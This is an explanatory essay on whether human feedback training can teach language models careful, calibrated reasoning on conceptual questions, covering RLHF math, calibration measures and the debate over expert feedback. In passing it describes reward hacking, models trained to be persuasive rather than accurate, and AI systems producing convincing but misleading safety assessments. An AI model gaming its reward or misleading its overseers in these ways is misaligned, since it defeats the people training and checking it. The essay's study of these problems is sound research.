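# Can human feedback train language models to reason carefully and with calibrated confidence?

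## How human feedback trains a language model, and what counts as careful reasoning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgments of their answers. People compare or score what a model writes, and an algorithm adjusts the model to give answers people would rate highly. The method suits goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as helpfulness or clarity. Researchers applied it to Atari games in 2017 and to language models from 2019. The method took its standard form with InstructGPT, a model OpenAI described in 2022. OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT in much the same way.

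Most users notice the effects of human feedback training in a model's tone and usefulness. It is much less settled whether the same training can make a model reason carefully and state its confidence accurately. This is hardest for conceptual questions, which have no accessible correct answer and no agreed method, though people can still make progress on them through argument. One example is whether an act can harm a person who would not have existed without it. Any feedback on such questions therefore has to rest on someone's judgment of the argument.

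### From comparisons to a trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) breaks the InstructGPT recipe into three stages. The recipe starts from a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from a very large body of web text. A base model continues text rather than answering questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with a question about the capital of Germany. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, engineers train the base model on example questions with good answers, about ten thousand of them in this early recipe, until it reliably replies.

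Next, the fine-tuned model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater, a person who judges outputs for training or evaluation, marks which is better. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Anthropic used the eight-point scale in its early work but reduced each judgment to a win or loss before training. This discards how much better the winning answer was, which limits what the model can learn from rankings. A win is also only relative, because the rater still picks an answer when both are wrong.

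Engineers use these records to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and outputs one number, *r(x, y)*. The Bradley-Terry formula, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, links those numbers to the raters' choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

When two answers have equal rewards, the formula predicts that each will win half of the comparisons. If the gap is 1, it predicts that the answer with the higher reward will win 73% of the time, and if the gap is 2, 88%. Training searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising the average negative logarithm of their predicted probabilities. The formula uses only the gap between rewards, so adding ten to every reward would not change its predictions. Rewards therefore rank answers relative to each other, but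 there is no fixed reward above which an answer is good.

In the last stage the fine-tuned model writes answers to a large set of prompts (31,000 in InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is only a stand-in for the raters, and a model that optimises hard against it will sooner or later find answers that it overrates. This is reward hacking: the measured reward rises without any improvement in what it was meant to measure. The usual guard is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

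$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here π is the model being trained and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities for possible answers differ. The constant β sets how strongly that difference is penalized, so a larger β keeps π closer to π_ref but leaves it less free to change in ways that increase reward. The penalty is common, but some training runs omit it, including those in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026).

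The reward is given once for the whole answer, which matters for reasoning because a single number for a thirty-step argument doesn't show which steps earned it. Researchers therefore distinguish outcome feedback, which judges only the final answer, from process feedback, which judges the steps that led to it. An outcome reward model learns from labels that mark the final answer right or wrong, so, as Lambert points out, its training does not account for reasoning errors that still lead to a correct answer. A process reward model learns from a label at the end of each step, typically −1 for incorrect, 0 for neutral and +1 for correct. Ordinary RLHF falls between the two because raters can consider the reasoning but record only a judgment of the whole answer.

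### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks don't need a human rater. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer and assigns the reward. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, gives the example of a model asked to add the prime numbers below 20. The program extracts the final number from the response and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77. For code, the program runs tests on what the model wrote. During training, the model samples several answers to each question, and the algorithm makes the correct ones more likely. This cycle repeats on the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times.

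This training can use the same optimiser as RLHF, but with a different reward. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sets out both objectives. RLHF uses a learned score of the whole response, while the other objective uses a function that equals 1 if the final answer matches a reference and 0 otherwise. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models successfully trained this way. Such models write out their reasoning at length, in what is called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer.

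A checker of this kind is much harder to exploit with pleasing answers than a reward model. But it needs a reference answer or a test, which a conceptual question doesn't have. It also checks only the result, so a derivation that reaches 77 through two errors that cancel out gets full reward.

### What current pipelines do, and where their feedback comes from

Developers now generally use both methods. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI that Lambert describes, used about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, then a short run of RLVR on some ten thousand prompts. DeepSeek R1 relied more on RLVR. Its developers ran RLVR until performance levelled off, and used preference-based reward models only in a final mixed stage. NVIDIA's pipeline in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) runs through supervised fine-tuning, RLVR and RLHF. It also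 trains specialist models and merges their skills into one model by distillation, in which the final model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities the specialists would have given each next word. DeepSeek used more than ten such specialists for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

The labels are now used more loosely. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) keeps a clear division. It uses checkers for tasks such as logic and code, and where no checker exists, a judge model compares responses with a fixed reference. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), however, applies the name RLVR to a single stage that covers chat and safety as well as mathematics and code.

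"Human" has loosened too. Several recent pipelines use AI feedback, judgments that a model makes in place of a person:

- In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, "RLHF" means reinforcement learning against a reward model that others had already released. The developers collected no new human labels, and they took only the prompts from a well-known set of human preferences.
- For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a judge model on HelpSteer3 (a dataset of human preferences), on votes from the public comparison site Arena, and on synthetic safety data.
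- The RLHF stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a large Qwen model as the judge. It reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before it scores them.
- DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model altogether for *DeepSeek-V4*. On tasks that are hard to verify, the model grades answers itself against written rubrics, with what its developers call "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

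Most of these systems still use people's judgments, but indirectly, to train the judge that produces the rewards. Cost explains much of the change. Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference at a dollar or more, and a model's at less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while model judgments are consistent but carry systematic biases into training. As Lambert notes, the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown outside the companies. A released model's habits, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence about the effects of human feedback in particular.

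### Careful reasoning as behaviour

A workable definition of careful reasoning lists features that an observer can check in the text. We need such a definition to ask whether training produces careful reasoning without guessing what goes on inside the model.

- The model checks its steps. If an experimenter plants a slip in the third line of a derivation and asks the model to carry on, it finds the slip before building on it.
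- It notices a false premise. Asked why Einstein failed mathematics at school, it replies that he did not.
- It weighs the strongest objection to its own view. An argument that longer prison sentences deter crime has to face the evidence that the likelihood of arrest matters more than the length of the sentence. Answering a feebler complaint does not count.
- It keeps its conclusions within the evidence. A trial on forty students supports a claim about those students, and perhaps about people much like them.

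Each of these behaviours can be imitated superficially. A model can write "let me double-check" and check nothing, add a paragraph on what critics might say that doesn't affect the argument, or hedge every sentence equally. The real behaviour sometimes affects the result, as when checking changes an answer. It also has to be selective. A model that disputes the premise of every question is no more careful than one that accepts them all, so a fair test mixes sound questions with flawed ones.

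### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that answers ten questions with 70% confidence in each answer and gets seven right is well calibrated on that set. If it had claimed 95% confidence in each, it would have been overconfident.

Two measures are common. Expected calibration error sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share that were right, and averages the gaps, with each group weighted by its size:

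$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

The Brier score is the average squared distance between each forecast *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. They can disagree, as three speakers with seven right answers out of ten illustrate:

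| Stated confidence | Right answers | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on all ten | 7 of 10 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% on five, 40% on five | 5 of 5, then 2 of 5 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| 95% on all ten | 7 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The speaker who says 70% every time has no calibration error, but their confidence doesn't help a listener tell good answers from bad ones. The speaker who separates the two has a small calibration error and a much better Brier score, because the Brier score also rewards high confidence in right answers. The overconfident speaker's Brier score is worse than the 0.25 someone would get by saying 50% every time. Studies that report only calibration error can therefore make a model look good even if it gives every answer about the same confidence.

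Ten answers are also far too few to judge calibration. A perfectly calibrated speaker who claims 90% confidence on each of five answers will get all five right about 59% of the time, so the 0.05 in the table could easily be luck. Both measures require knowing which answers were right, and nobody can fill in *o* for a conceptual question. A study of confidence on such questions has to measure something related, such as calibration on similar questions whose answers can be checked.

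### Looking careful, using a skill, gaining a skill

When people say that RLHF improves reasoning, they may mean that it makes answers look more careful, that it gets a model to use skills it already has, or that it creates skills the model lacked. If only the appearance improves, raters are rewarding something that may mislead them. If training brings out existing skills, fairly crude feedback might be enough, because raters only have to recognise good reasoning when the model happens to produce it. Creating new skills requires better feedback, which must either contain information the model doesn't have or be accurate enough to pick out the rare successes from the model's own trial and error.

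Lambert gives some support to each reading. He describes preference training as largely a matter of style, but he rejects the view that post-training (all the training that follows the base model) is superficial. He sets out an "elicitation" theory that post-training extracts abilities already present in the base model. His example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed only the post-training. That gain alone doesn't prove the theory, because new training data could also have taught the model new things. Lambert himself expects the theory to hold mainly for lighter post-training than the largest models receive.

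Better evidence comes from tests for which the three claims predict different results. To check whether the answers only look better, researchers can score them against a key, or compare them after removing differences in length and format. If the advantage disappears, it was style. To check whether the skill is new, researchers can give the untrained model many attempts and measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. If the base model catches up with the trained one as *k* grows, training has mostly made an existing ability more reliable. If the trained model keeps solving problems that the base model never solves in thousands of attempts, new skill is the better explanation.

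Yin and colleagues ran versions of these tests on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open base model, after training it on 5,000 open-ended chat prompts with a preference-based reward model that was given no reference answers. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 71.6% to 79.2%, almost level with the 79.8% from RLVR on mathematics. One point of the gain came from fewer correctly reasoned answers being in the wrong format; the rest came from a fall in reasoning errors, from 26.6% to 20.0%. Pass@k on 90 harder problems also improved at every *k* up to 32.

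Style alone cannot explain a result like that, at least in mathematics. But 32 attempts are too few to show what the base model could eventually solve, so training may have taught a new skill or drawn out one the model already had. The rewards also came from a reward model, not directly from people. The chat-trained model also beat the RLVR model on open-ended questions, 77.0 to 62.8, after a correction for length and formatting. However, another language model judged the answers, and the correction does not adjust for a confident tone or the appearance of rigour.

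Conceptual questions have no answer key, so the same tests must be adapted. Experimenters can plant a false premise or an invalid step in an argument whose conclusion is open, because they know how a model should respond to the flaw even without knowing the answer to the question. They can also sample the base model many times and ask experts, who don't know which model wrote each answer, whether any answer includes the strongest objection. If some do, and the trained model raises the objection every time, training has made the model more reliable. If none do, but experts regularly find the objection in the trained model's answers, training has probably added something the base model lacked.

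## The argument that careful reasoning needs intensive human feedback

Judging whether a model has raised the strongest objection to an argument takes a person who can tell good reasoning from bad. Some researchers think that training a model to reason well about conceptual questions takes such a person too. Among them are Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Their writings with colleagues supply most of an argument that runs roughly like this:

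1. Many important questions, in philosophy, in strategy and in parts of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend), have no answer that anyone can check.
2. Skill that a model gains on checkable tasks doesn't carry over to these questions well enough.
3. The text that base models learn from mixes good reasoning with bad, so imitating it doesn't select the good.
4. Competent people can recognise good reasoning when someone shows it to them.

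Therefore the judgments of competent people must supply the training signal.

Cooper and Oesterheld are more cautious than that "must". *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents their work as a way to measure and improve a skill that people will need to manage the risks of AI, and it uses models as raters for part of that work. Cooper also wrote that posts "properly arguing the case for this kind of work" were still to come. The strong conclusion follows only if the objections to each premise fail.

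### Questions nobody can check

The same subject often includes both questions that have an answer key and questions that don't. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, give the example of voting. A proof can settle whether a set of voting axioms contradicts itself, but which properties a voting rule ought to have is a conceptual question. The group's test on decision theory, the study of how to choose well, is similarly divided. It has 407 multiple-choice questions that measure ability, and 130 more about a model's attitudes that don't count toward the score.

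Cooper gives two reasons why checking is hard in AI safety. Much of the work concerns systems more capable than any human, and there is no obvious class of past cases to compare them with. Some decisions may also have to be right the first time, which would rule out trial and error.

Some of these questions do get answered, but too late. Joe Carlsmith makes this point in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* about forecasts and about arguments that a new system is safe to release. Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in his own name, suggests that researchers can instead grade old or short-range forecasts, and safety arguments for lower-stakes releases. Ethics has no similar workaround, because knowing where opinion has settled doesn't show whether that opinion is right. So the premise holds firmly for ethics and much of philosophy, but less firmly for strategy, where checkable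 forecasts could supply part of the training signal.

Logic provides a partial check even in philosophy. A model that gives a claim A a probability of 40% shouldn't give "A and B" a probability of 50%, and a program can catch the mistake without knowing whether A is true. Cooper and colleagues score models on 567 such constraints that they approved by hand. But consistency is a weak standard, since a model that answered 50% to both questions would pass this test, as would a person with consistent but unreasonable views.

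### Whether skill carries over from mathematics and code

Cooper and colleagues argue that training depends on plentiful data and reliable feedback, so models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify. They cite a 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that AI agents had significantly worse judgment than human experts, and relayed accounts of agents doing exceptionally well on problems where progress is easy to check. This unevenness is weaker evidence than it looks, because training on mathematics could have improved a model's judgment a good deal while improving its mathematics even more.

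The 2025 paper has more direct evidence. Extended "thinking" made little difference to how well models judged critiques of arguments. Cooper and colleagues cannot see how companies train this thinking, but their best guess is that the training is mostly on mathematics and code and doesn't generalise. In the same tests, though, generally stronger models were also better judges, so some skill may still transfer. Settling the matter would require testing a single model on conceptual questions before and after training it on checkable ones.

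In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog uses an analogy with evolution to argue that transfer might be enough. Our ancestors did not have more children because they could solve puzzles in decision theory. Evolution selected for a broad ability to reason, and some philosophical knowledge came with it. Training for general intelligence might have the same by-product. The essay presents this only as a serious possibility, because reflection may just make beliefs consistent, in which case a thinker who started with mistaken beliefs would stay wrong. The analogy also leaves out that people become good at philosophy through years of feedback from competent judges, the teachers and colleagues who find flaws in their arguments.

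The same essay describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman that would make the transfer deliberate. Developers would train many highly capable systems to follow different rules of reasoning. One might give intuitions a lot of weight, and another might prefer simple theories to ones that fit the evidence closely. The developers would see which rules did best in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, then put unverifiable questions to the systems that followed those rules. Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan, but notes that the best rules for science may be the wrong ones for ethics, where a right answer may depend on starting from the right intuitions. The tests couldn't reveal this problem, because they would only use questions whose answers can be checked.

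Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to become capable of good philosophy eventually, whatever their developers do. He adds that the timing may matter, because researchers want earlier systems to help with safety work, and those systems may need specialised data. The premise is therefore plausible for the next generations of models, but very little evidence supports it as a claim about what training on checkable tasks could ever achieve.

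### Good and bad reasoning in the same text

A base model learns to continue a muddled argument as readily as a sharp one, because both occur in its training text. Cooper and colleagues say only that this text "presumably" contains conceptual reasoning of high and low quality. They infer that it might take some effort to bring out a model's philosophical ability, which few people would dispute.

But the premise only weakly supports the need for *intensive* feedback, since crude feedback may be enough to bring out reasoning the model can already do. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a follow-up using the same dataset, reports that simple fine-tuning can bring out a model's ability to evaluate such arguments.

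Developers could also train the model to imitate selected examples of good reasoning. Carlsmith recommends using reasoning of the highest human standard. He especially wants examples of someone extending a principle to a new case they have actually faced, which academic papers seldom contain. Human judgment then goes into choosing the examples instead of rating the model's outputs, and whoever chooses them needs the same taste as a rater. This may well be cheaper, because developers can reuse a good collection. But unlike a rater's feedback, fixed examples can't be adapted to the model's own mistakes.

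Selection by feedback can also go wrong. Cooper and colleagues point out that training a model to please its users could worsen its judgment, and that safety training could make it less willing to question widely accepted ideas, as philosophers need to do.

### Recognising a good argument

Cooper and colleagues claim that people can judge an argument more easily than a conclusion. They add that judging is easier still when people can see what others have already said, and sometimes when they judge one feature at a time. Nobody in this debate claims that experts can tell whether utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that does the most good overall, is true.

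Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism. Bob could reply that it clashes with common intuitions about cases where saving several people means killing one, or that it has problems when amounts of good are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that both replies are sensible, that the clash with intuition is more central, and that the point about infinity loses nearly all its force if Alice has limited her theory to finite cases. According to the paper, philosophers have settled few of their large debates, but both sides often accept the same arguments as important.

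Judges may even be able to assess work that is better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog remarks that it's easier to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, doubt that judges are this reliable. They write that alignment research contains many "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. If AI systems take over that research, they argue, the systems could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments without any intent to deceive, because their human supervisors would repeatedly miss the same errors. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith also describes "humans think about it" as "a comparatively underpowered mode of evaluation".

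How much a judge can recognise depends on the judge. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith doubts that the proposed techniques for assisting raters could enable average workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to evaluate new string theory research. In philosophy, people disagree even about who the experts are. One commenter on the essay observed that scientists with good judgment can gather evidence until their opponents have to give in, but philosophers mostly can't, so weak philosophers can keep their standing and appoint others like themselves.

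Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written for years about the nature of philosophy and how people make progress in it, considers good philosophical taste both rare and hard to explain. A reader replied to him that an analytic philosopher and a phenomenologist may each deny that the other's preferred answer is philosophy at all. This limits the "competent people" to a small group whose membership others will contest, though it doesn't refute the premise. If members of such a group agree in their ratings, the reason may be good judgment or a shared education.

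### What a judge cannot see is missing

Even a good judge of arguments may fail to notice what an argument leaves out. This problem came up in a long exchange in the comments under Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research.

One commenter argued that empirical feedback alone would not produce a good AI scientist except by luck, though companies would have a commercial reason to find something that did. Ordinary science, he said, relies on people realizing that an experiment isn't measuring what it was thought to measure. For example, he had looked up how quickly neurons reabsorb certain chemical messengers and found figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10. As far as he could tell, the lower figure came from experiments that timed how long the chemical took to leave the gap between two neurons. The experimenters had assumed that it left by reabsorption, but he believed it mostly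 drifted away. Repeating both experiments would have reproduced both numbers, so progress required someone to question what one experiment was measuring.

Carlsmith replied that he defines conceptual research by how it can be evaluated, whatever kind of thinking went into it. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test it. If a model suggested that reabsorption was slower than the clearing of the gap, biologists could plausibly test that too.

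The commenter disagreed because a researcher can usually check whether a paper lacks a key idea that a model identifies as missing, but nobody can check that nothing is missing when the model finds no fault. He had seen models accept an analysis without ever mentioning a basic confusion in it.

Another participant hoped that enough reinforcement learning would make a model raise nearly everything relevant. He also proposed two less demanding standards: the model could raise whatever considerations it knows well, or do not much worse than human researchers. The first commenter replied that such a plan rests on an assumption nobody can verify, and that heavy reinforcement learning tends to lead to reward hacking. Carlsmith thought "generic pessimism" of this kind was not enough. Developers who want a model to propose a better network design also depend on it to offer its best ideas, and he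 wanted reasons why alignment research would be harder. The commenter roughly agreed with him on this narrower point.

Carlsmith's reply works for the comparison he had in mind, but omissions remain a serious problem for human feedback. Raters score what is on the page, so an answer that leaves out the decisive objection can score as high as one to which no such objection exists. When that happens, training does not reward the model for looking for the objection. Comparing two answers helps if one of them contains the objection, since the rater can see what the other lacks. If neither does, the rater has to think of it unaided. Experts could write down the main objections before they read the model's answer, which would make it possible to test whether the model matches human researchers, but they would still miss any objection that had not occurred to them.

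### Models and rubrics in place of people

Companies already replace much human feedback with model judgments, and the proponents' own results suggest that this can work for rating arguments. Cooper and colleagues give a model their scoring rubric and a few rated critiques of a position, then ask it to rate a new critique of the same position. They describe its ratings as "fairly accurate". The method still needs experts to rate the examples in the prompt, but far fewer of them.

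A rubric without such examples gives less protection. One argument in the 2025 dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to a critique, the premise about her belief already contains an "ought". This is mistaken because the premise only reports what she believes. The moral claim comes in with the assumption that all her beliefs are true.

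Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Claude Opus 4, a model Anthropic released in 2025, gave it 0.9 after confidently working through the scoring criteria one by one. Cooper and colleagues count this among the model's largest mistakes but call this kind of failure fairly typical. Including examples in the prompt prevented only some such failures.

Bentham's Bulldog proposes that human philosophers grade models on how well they reason, whatever conclusion they reach, and that developers use the grades to improve the models. The improved models would then grade the next generation, and so on. Each step works only if graders can recognise philosophy better than their own, and Bentham's Bulldog concedes that graders may at some point be unable to do this. The proposed safeguard is to train several models separately and trust them where they agree. But if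 the first human graders share a blind spot, every later model could inherit it, and the models would then agree on the same error.

### Capability and disposition

The four premises treat good reasoning as a skill that a model may lack. Carlsmith distinguishes *capability*, which is being good at the sort of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, from *disposition*, which is actually doing that sort of philosophy when the occasion arises. A system far more intelligent than people would be able to predict how people would extend their ethics to a strange new case, but might not be inclined to reason that way itself. Carlsmith therefore considers disposition the larger concern, and the problem is to get a model to use an ability it has.

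On this view, human feedback is used less to teach skills and more to select among them, so the claim that skill doesn't transfer matters less. Carlsmith also gives a reason for human involvement that doesn't depend on the four premises. There may be no objectively correct way to extend existing moral practice to, say, medical experiments on pigs, but people may still care that a system extends it in *their* way. Their considered judgments would then partly determine which answers are right, and training on mathematics couldn't replace them.

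However, the judgments would need careful thought, and a capable model could influence them. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that has to decide whether some way of dealing with people is manipulative. It could ask them, but it might predict that they would give opposite answers depending on how it worded the question. Human judgments are least reliable as a training signal in such cases.

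Wei Dai worries that AI systems could come to seem much better at philosophy while improving little. When he wrote, almost nobody trusted them to do philosophy, because they were plainly bad at it. If they seemed much better, many more people would trust them, and it could be hard to talk those people out of it. Human feedback could make this problem worse, because raters who reward arguments for being persuasive will make a model persuasive, whether or not it gets better at philosophy.

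### Many judgments or careful ones

After DeepSeek released R1, a forum user asked why companies didn't apply RLHF to reasoning models and reinforce the chains of thought behind highly rated answers. Someone replied that DeepSeek seemed to have done this already, in R1's later stage of reinforcement learning. So if current models argue carelessly about conceptual questions, it can't be because nobody has tried preference training on them. Proponents of intensive feedback need to show that feedback of a different quality or quantity would work better.

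"Intensive" can refer to either. It may mean a great many judgments, or a smaller number from experts who take their time, and the two correct different faults. Suppose that each rating of an argument misses its true quality by a bias *b* that all raters share, plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The average of *n* independent ratings then has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

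On a scale from 0 to 1, with *b* = 0.2 and σ = 0.4, a single rating has an expected squared error of 0.20. Averaging a hundred ratings reduces that to about 0.042, but adding more can't bring it below 0.04, because averaging removes the raters' inconsistency and not the errors they share. Slower work by better judges might reduce the shared bias too, at least where it comes from haste or from overlooking a possible reading of the text.

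Cooper and Oesterheld's group chose to have experts spend a long time on each rating. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, which announced an early version, reports that a single rating takes at least several minutes and sometimes more than thirty. The raters also met for about eight hours to discuss their disagreements over a set of 50 critiques. By August 2026 Cooper and colleagues had 2,140 ratings, while preference training can use hundreds of thousands of comparisons. At ten minutes each, 300,000 judgments would take one expert about 25 years of full-time work.

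Experts who work at that pace can't replace ordinary raters in RLHF. A reward model would have to extend their few judgments to the many answers that training produces, and *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* presents its fine-tuned judge as a step towards such a model. The most practical version of the argument therefore also relies on AI feedback, with the experts' ratings as the standard.

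## Theory: what comparisons between answers can and cannot teach

Whether a rater spends ten seconds or thirty minutes on a judgment, an algorithm must then turn it into a change in the model. Some of what happens at that step follows from the mathematics alone, and parts of it are discouraging even if raters never make a mistake.

### How a slight preference becomes near certainty

The penalised objective from the standard recipe has an exact solution. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is the average of *r(x, y)* − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the model's answers. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so this expression must be the same for every answer. Solving for π gives

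$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where *Z(x)* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the same reweighting as an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a penalty. Actual training only approximates it.

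Take two answers that the starting model gives equally often, with a reward gap of 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters prefer the better one 62% of the time. With β = 0.1, the trained model's odds are *e* to the power of 0.5/0.1, or about 148:1. In general,

$$\text{odds after training} = \text{odds before} \times (\text{raters' odds})^{1/\beta}$$

so at β = 0.1 the algorithm raises the raters' odds of 1.65:1 to the tenth power. At β = 1 the trained model would simply reproduce the raters' 62:38 split.

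Training can therefore bring out a skill that the model rarely uses. Suppose the starting model raises a strong objection a thousandth as often as a weak one. At β = 0.1, the strong objection becomes as common as the weak one if raters prefer it to the weak one about two times in three. But the formula multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so an answer that the starting model practically never gives will stay rare unless its reward is far higher than the others'.

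The same arithmetic applies when the 62% comes from a preference for confident wording. It also hides disagreement among experts. If 38% of experts firmly hold a minority view on a conceptual question, the formula treats them like a single expert who wavers, and the trained model expresses the minority view about once in 150 answers. Sampling the model's answers repeatedly would therefore give a very misleading picture of how open the question is.

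### What a ranking leaves out

Many comparisons of the same two answers can at least hint at how much better one of them is, but a single comparison can't. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) analyze what can be lost without this information. They assume that the algorithm can request unlimited, error-free comparisons of any pair of answers to any question. The only restriction is that the feedback is ordinal, meaning it ranks answers without scoring them.

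In this model of post-training, a pretrained network contains a fixed set of skills, called circuits, each of which can produce an answer to any question. Post-training adds no skills and only changes how questions are routed to them. The network converts each question into an internal representation, then a rule assigns a skill, or a random mixture of skills, to each representation. There are far more possible questions than representations, so questions that need different treatment often end up with the same skill.

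This is close to the "elicitation" theory that Lambert describes. Zhao and colleagues cite three findings in its favour: training on another model's chains of thought helps even when those chains contain errors, reinforcement learning on a single example works well, and base models already show reasoning behaviours such as backtracking. Their results do not cover any new skills that post-training creates.

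They then treat routing as an election in which the questions are voters and the skills are candidates. Each question ranks the skills by how well they answer it. The Borda count, a voting rule, gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot, and the highest total wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell had earlier shown that standard RLHF is equivalent to this rule.

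Zhao and colleagues give an example with three questions that the model cannot tell apart, so that it has to use one strategy for all of them. They label the strategies with letters and leave two of the utilities (the values of the answers) open. With descriptive names and numbers that meet their conditions, the example looks like this:

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
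|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Dispute the premise | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Check, then answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

Checking does slightly worse than direct answering on the two easy questions and much better on the third, so it has the highest total. But it isn't the best strategy for any single question, and direct answering wins the vote. The rankings show that direct answering beat checking twice and lost once, but not the margins, which were 0.1 for each win and 0.5 for the loss.

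Training then amplifies the mistake until the model almost always makes it. Suppose a reward model that also can't tell the questions apart learns from one comparison of every pair on every question. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives direct answering a reward about 0.47 higher than checking. If the two strategies start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the trained model answers directly more than a hundred times for each time it checks.

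The loss here is modest, 2 instead of 2.3, and a different algorithm could have chosen checking. But if checking were worth only 0.1 on each question, every ranking in the table would stay the same, so that algorithm would still choose checking, for a total of 0.3. An algorithm that has only the rankings cannot distinguish these two situations.

### How large the loss can get

Zhao and colleagues turn this ambiguity into a general result, their Theorem 3.3. Take any pretrained model with *m* skills and any training algorithm that uses only comparisons. If there are far more possible questions than skills or representations, some set of utilities exists for which

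$$\frac{\text{average utility of the best model that post-training could reach}}{\text{average utility of the model it does reach}} \;\ge\; \Omega(\sqrt{m})$$

The notation Ω(√*m*) means the ratio is at least some fixed multiple of √*m*. The result holds even if the utilities of the *m* skills add up to 1 on every question.

A simplified version of the proof, with 100 skills, shows where the loss comes from. The questions fall into ten groups that look alike to the model, and a different skill ranks highest for each group. Any mixture of skills the algorithm produces gives at least one of these ten skills a probability of at most 0.1. We can then choose utilities that make this skill worth 1 on its own group and every skill worth about 0.01 on the other groups, with tiny differences that preserve the rankings. The trained model averages at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019. A model that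 always used the low-probability skill would average 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, nearly six times as much.

The theorem describes a worst case, in which someone sets the utilities after the algorithm has made its choice, so that the choice turns out badly. A tenth of the questions then depend entirely on one skill, and the rest hardly depend on anything. Careful reasoning may follow a milder version of this pattern, since a model can answer most questions well without it but gets a few badly wrong. But the theorem doesn't show that it does, and nobody knows how to count the "skills" in a real network, so √*m* can't be used to make predictions about any actual model.

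### When inconsistent raters help

Noise in raters' choices can supply some of the information that rankings lack. If raters disagree more often about close calls than about clear ones, the rate of disagreement indicates how large the difference is. Under the exponential form of Bradley-Terry noise, which is the formula from the standard recipe with true utility in place of the learned reward, checking becomes the Borda winner in the example above, as it should. Direct answering now beats checking only 52.5% of the time on each easy question and loses 62% of the time on the hard one, so checking wins 52.4% of the time averaged over all three questions. Checking also does better than direct answering against disputing the premise.

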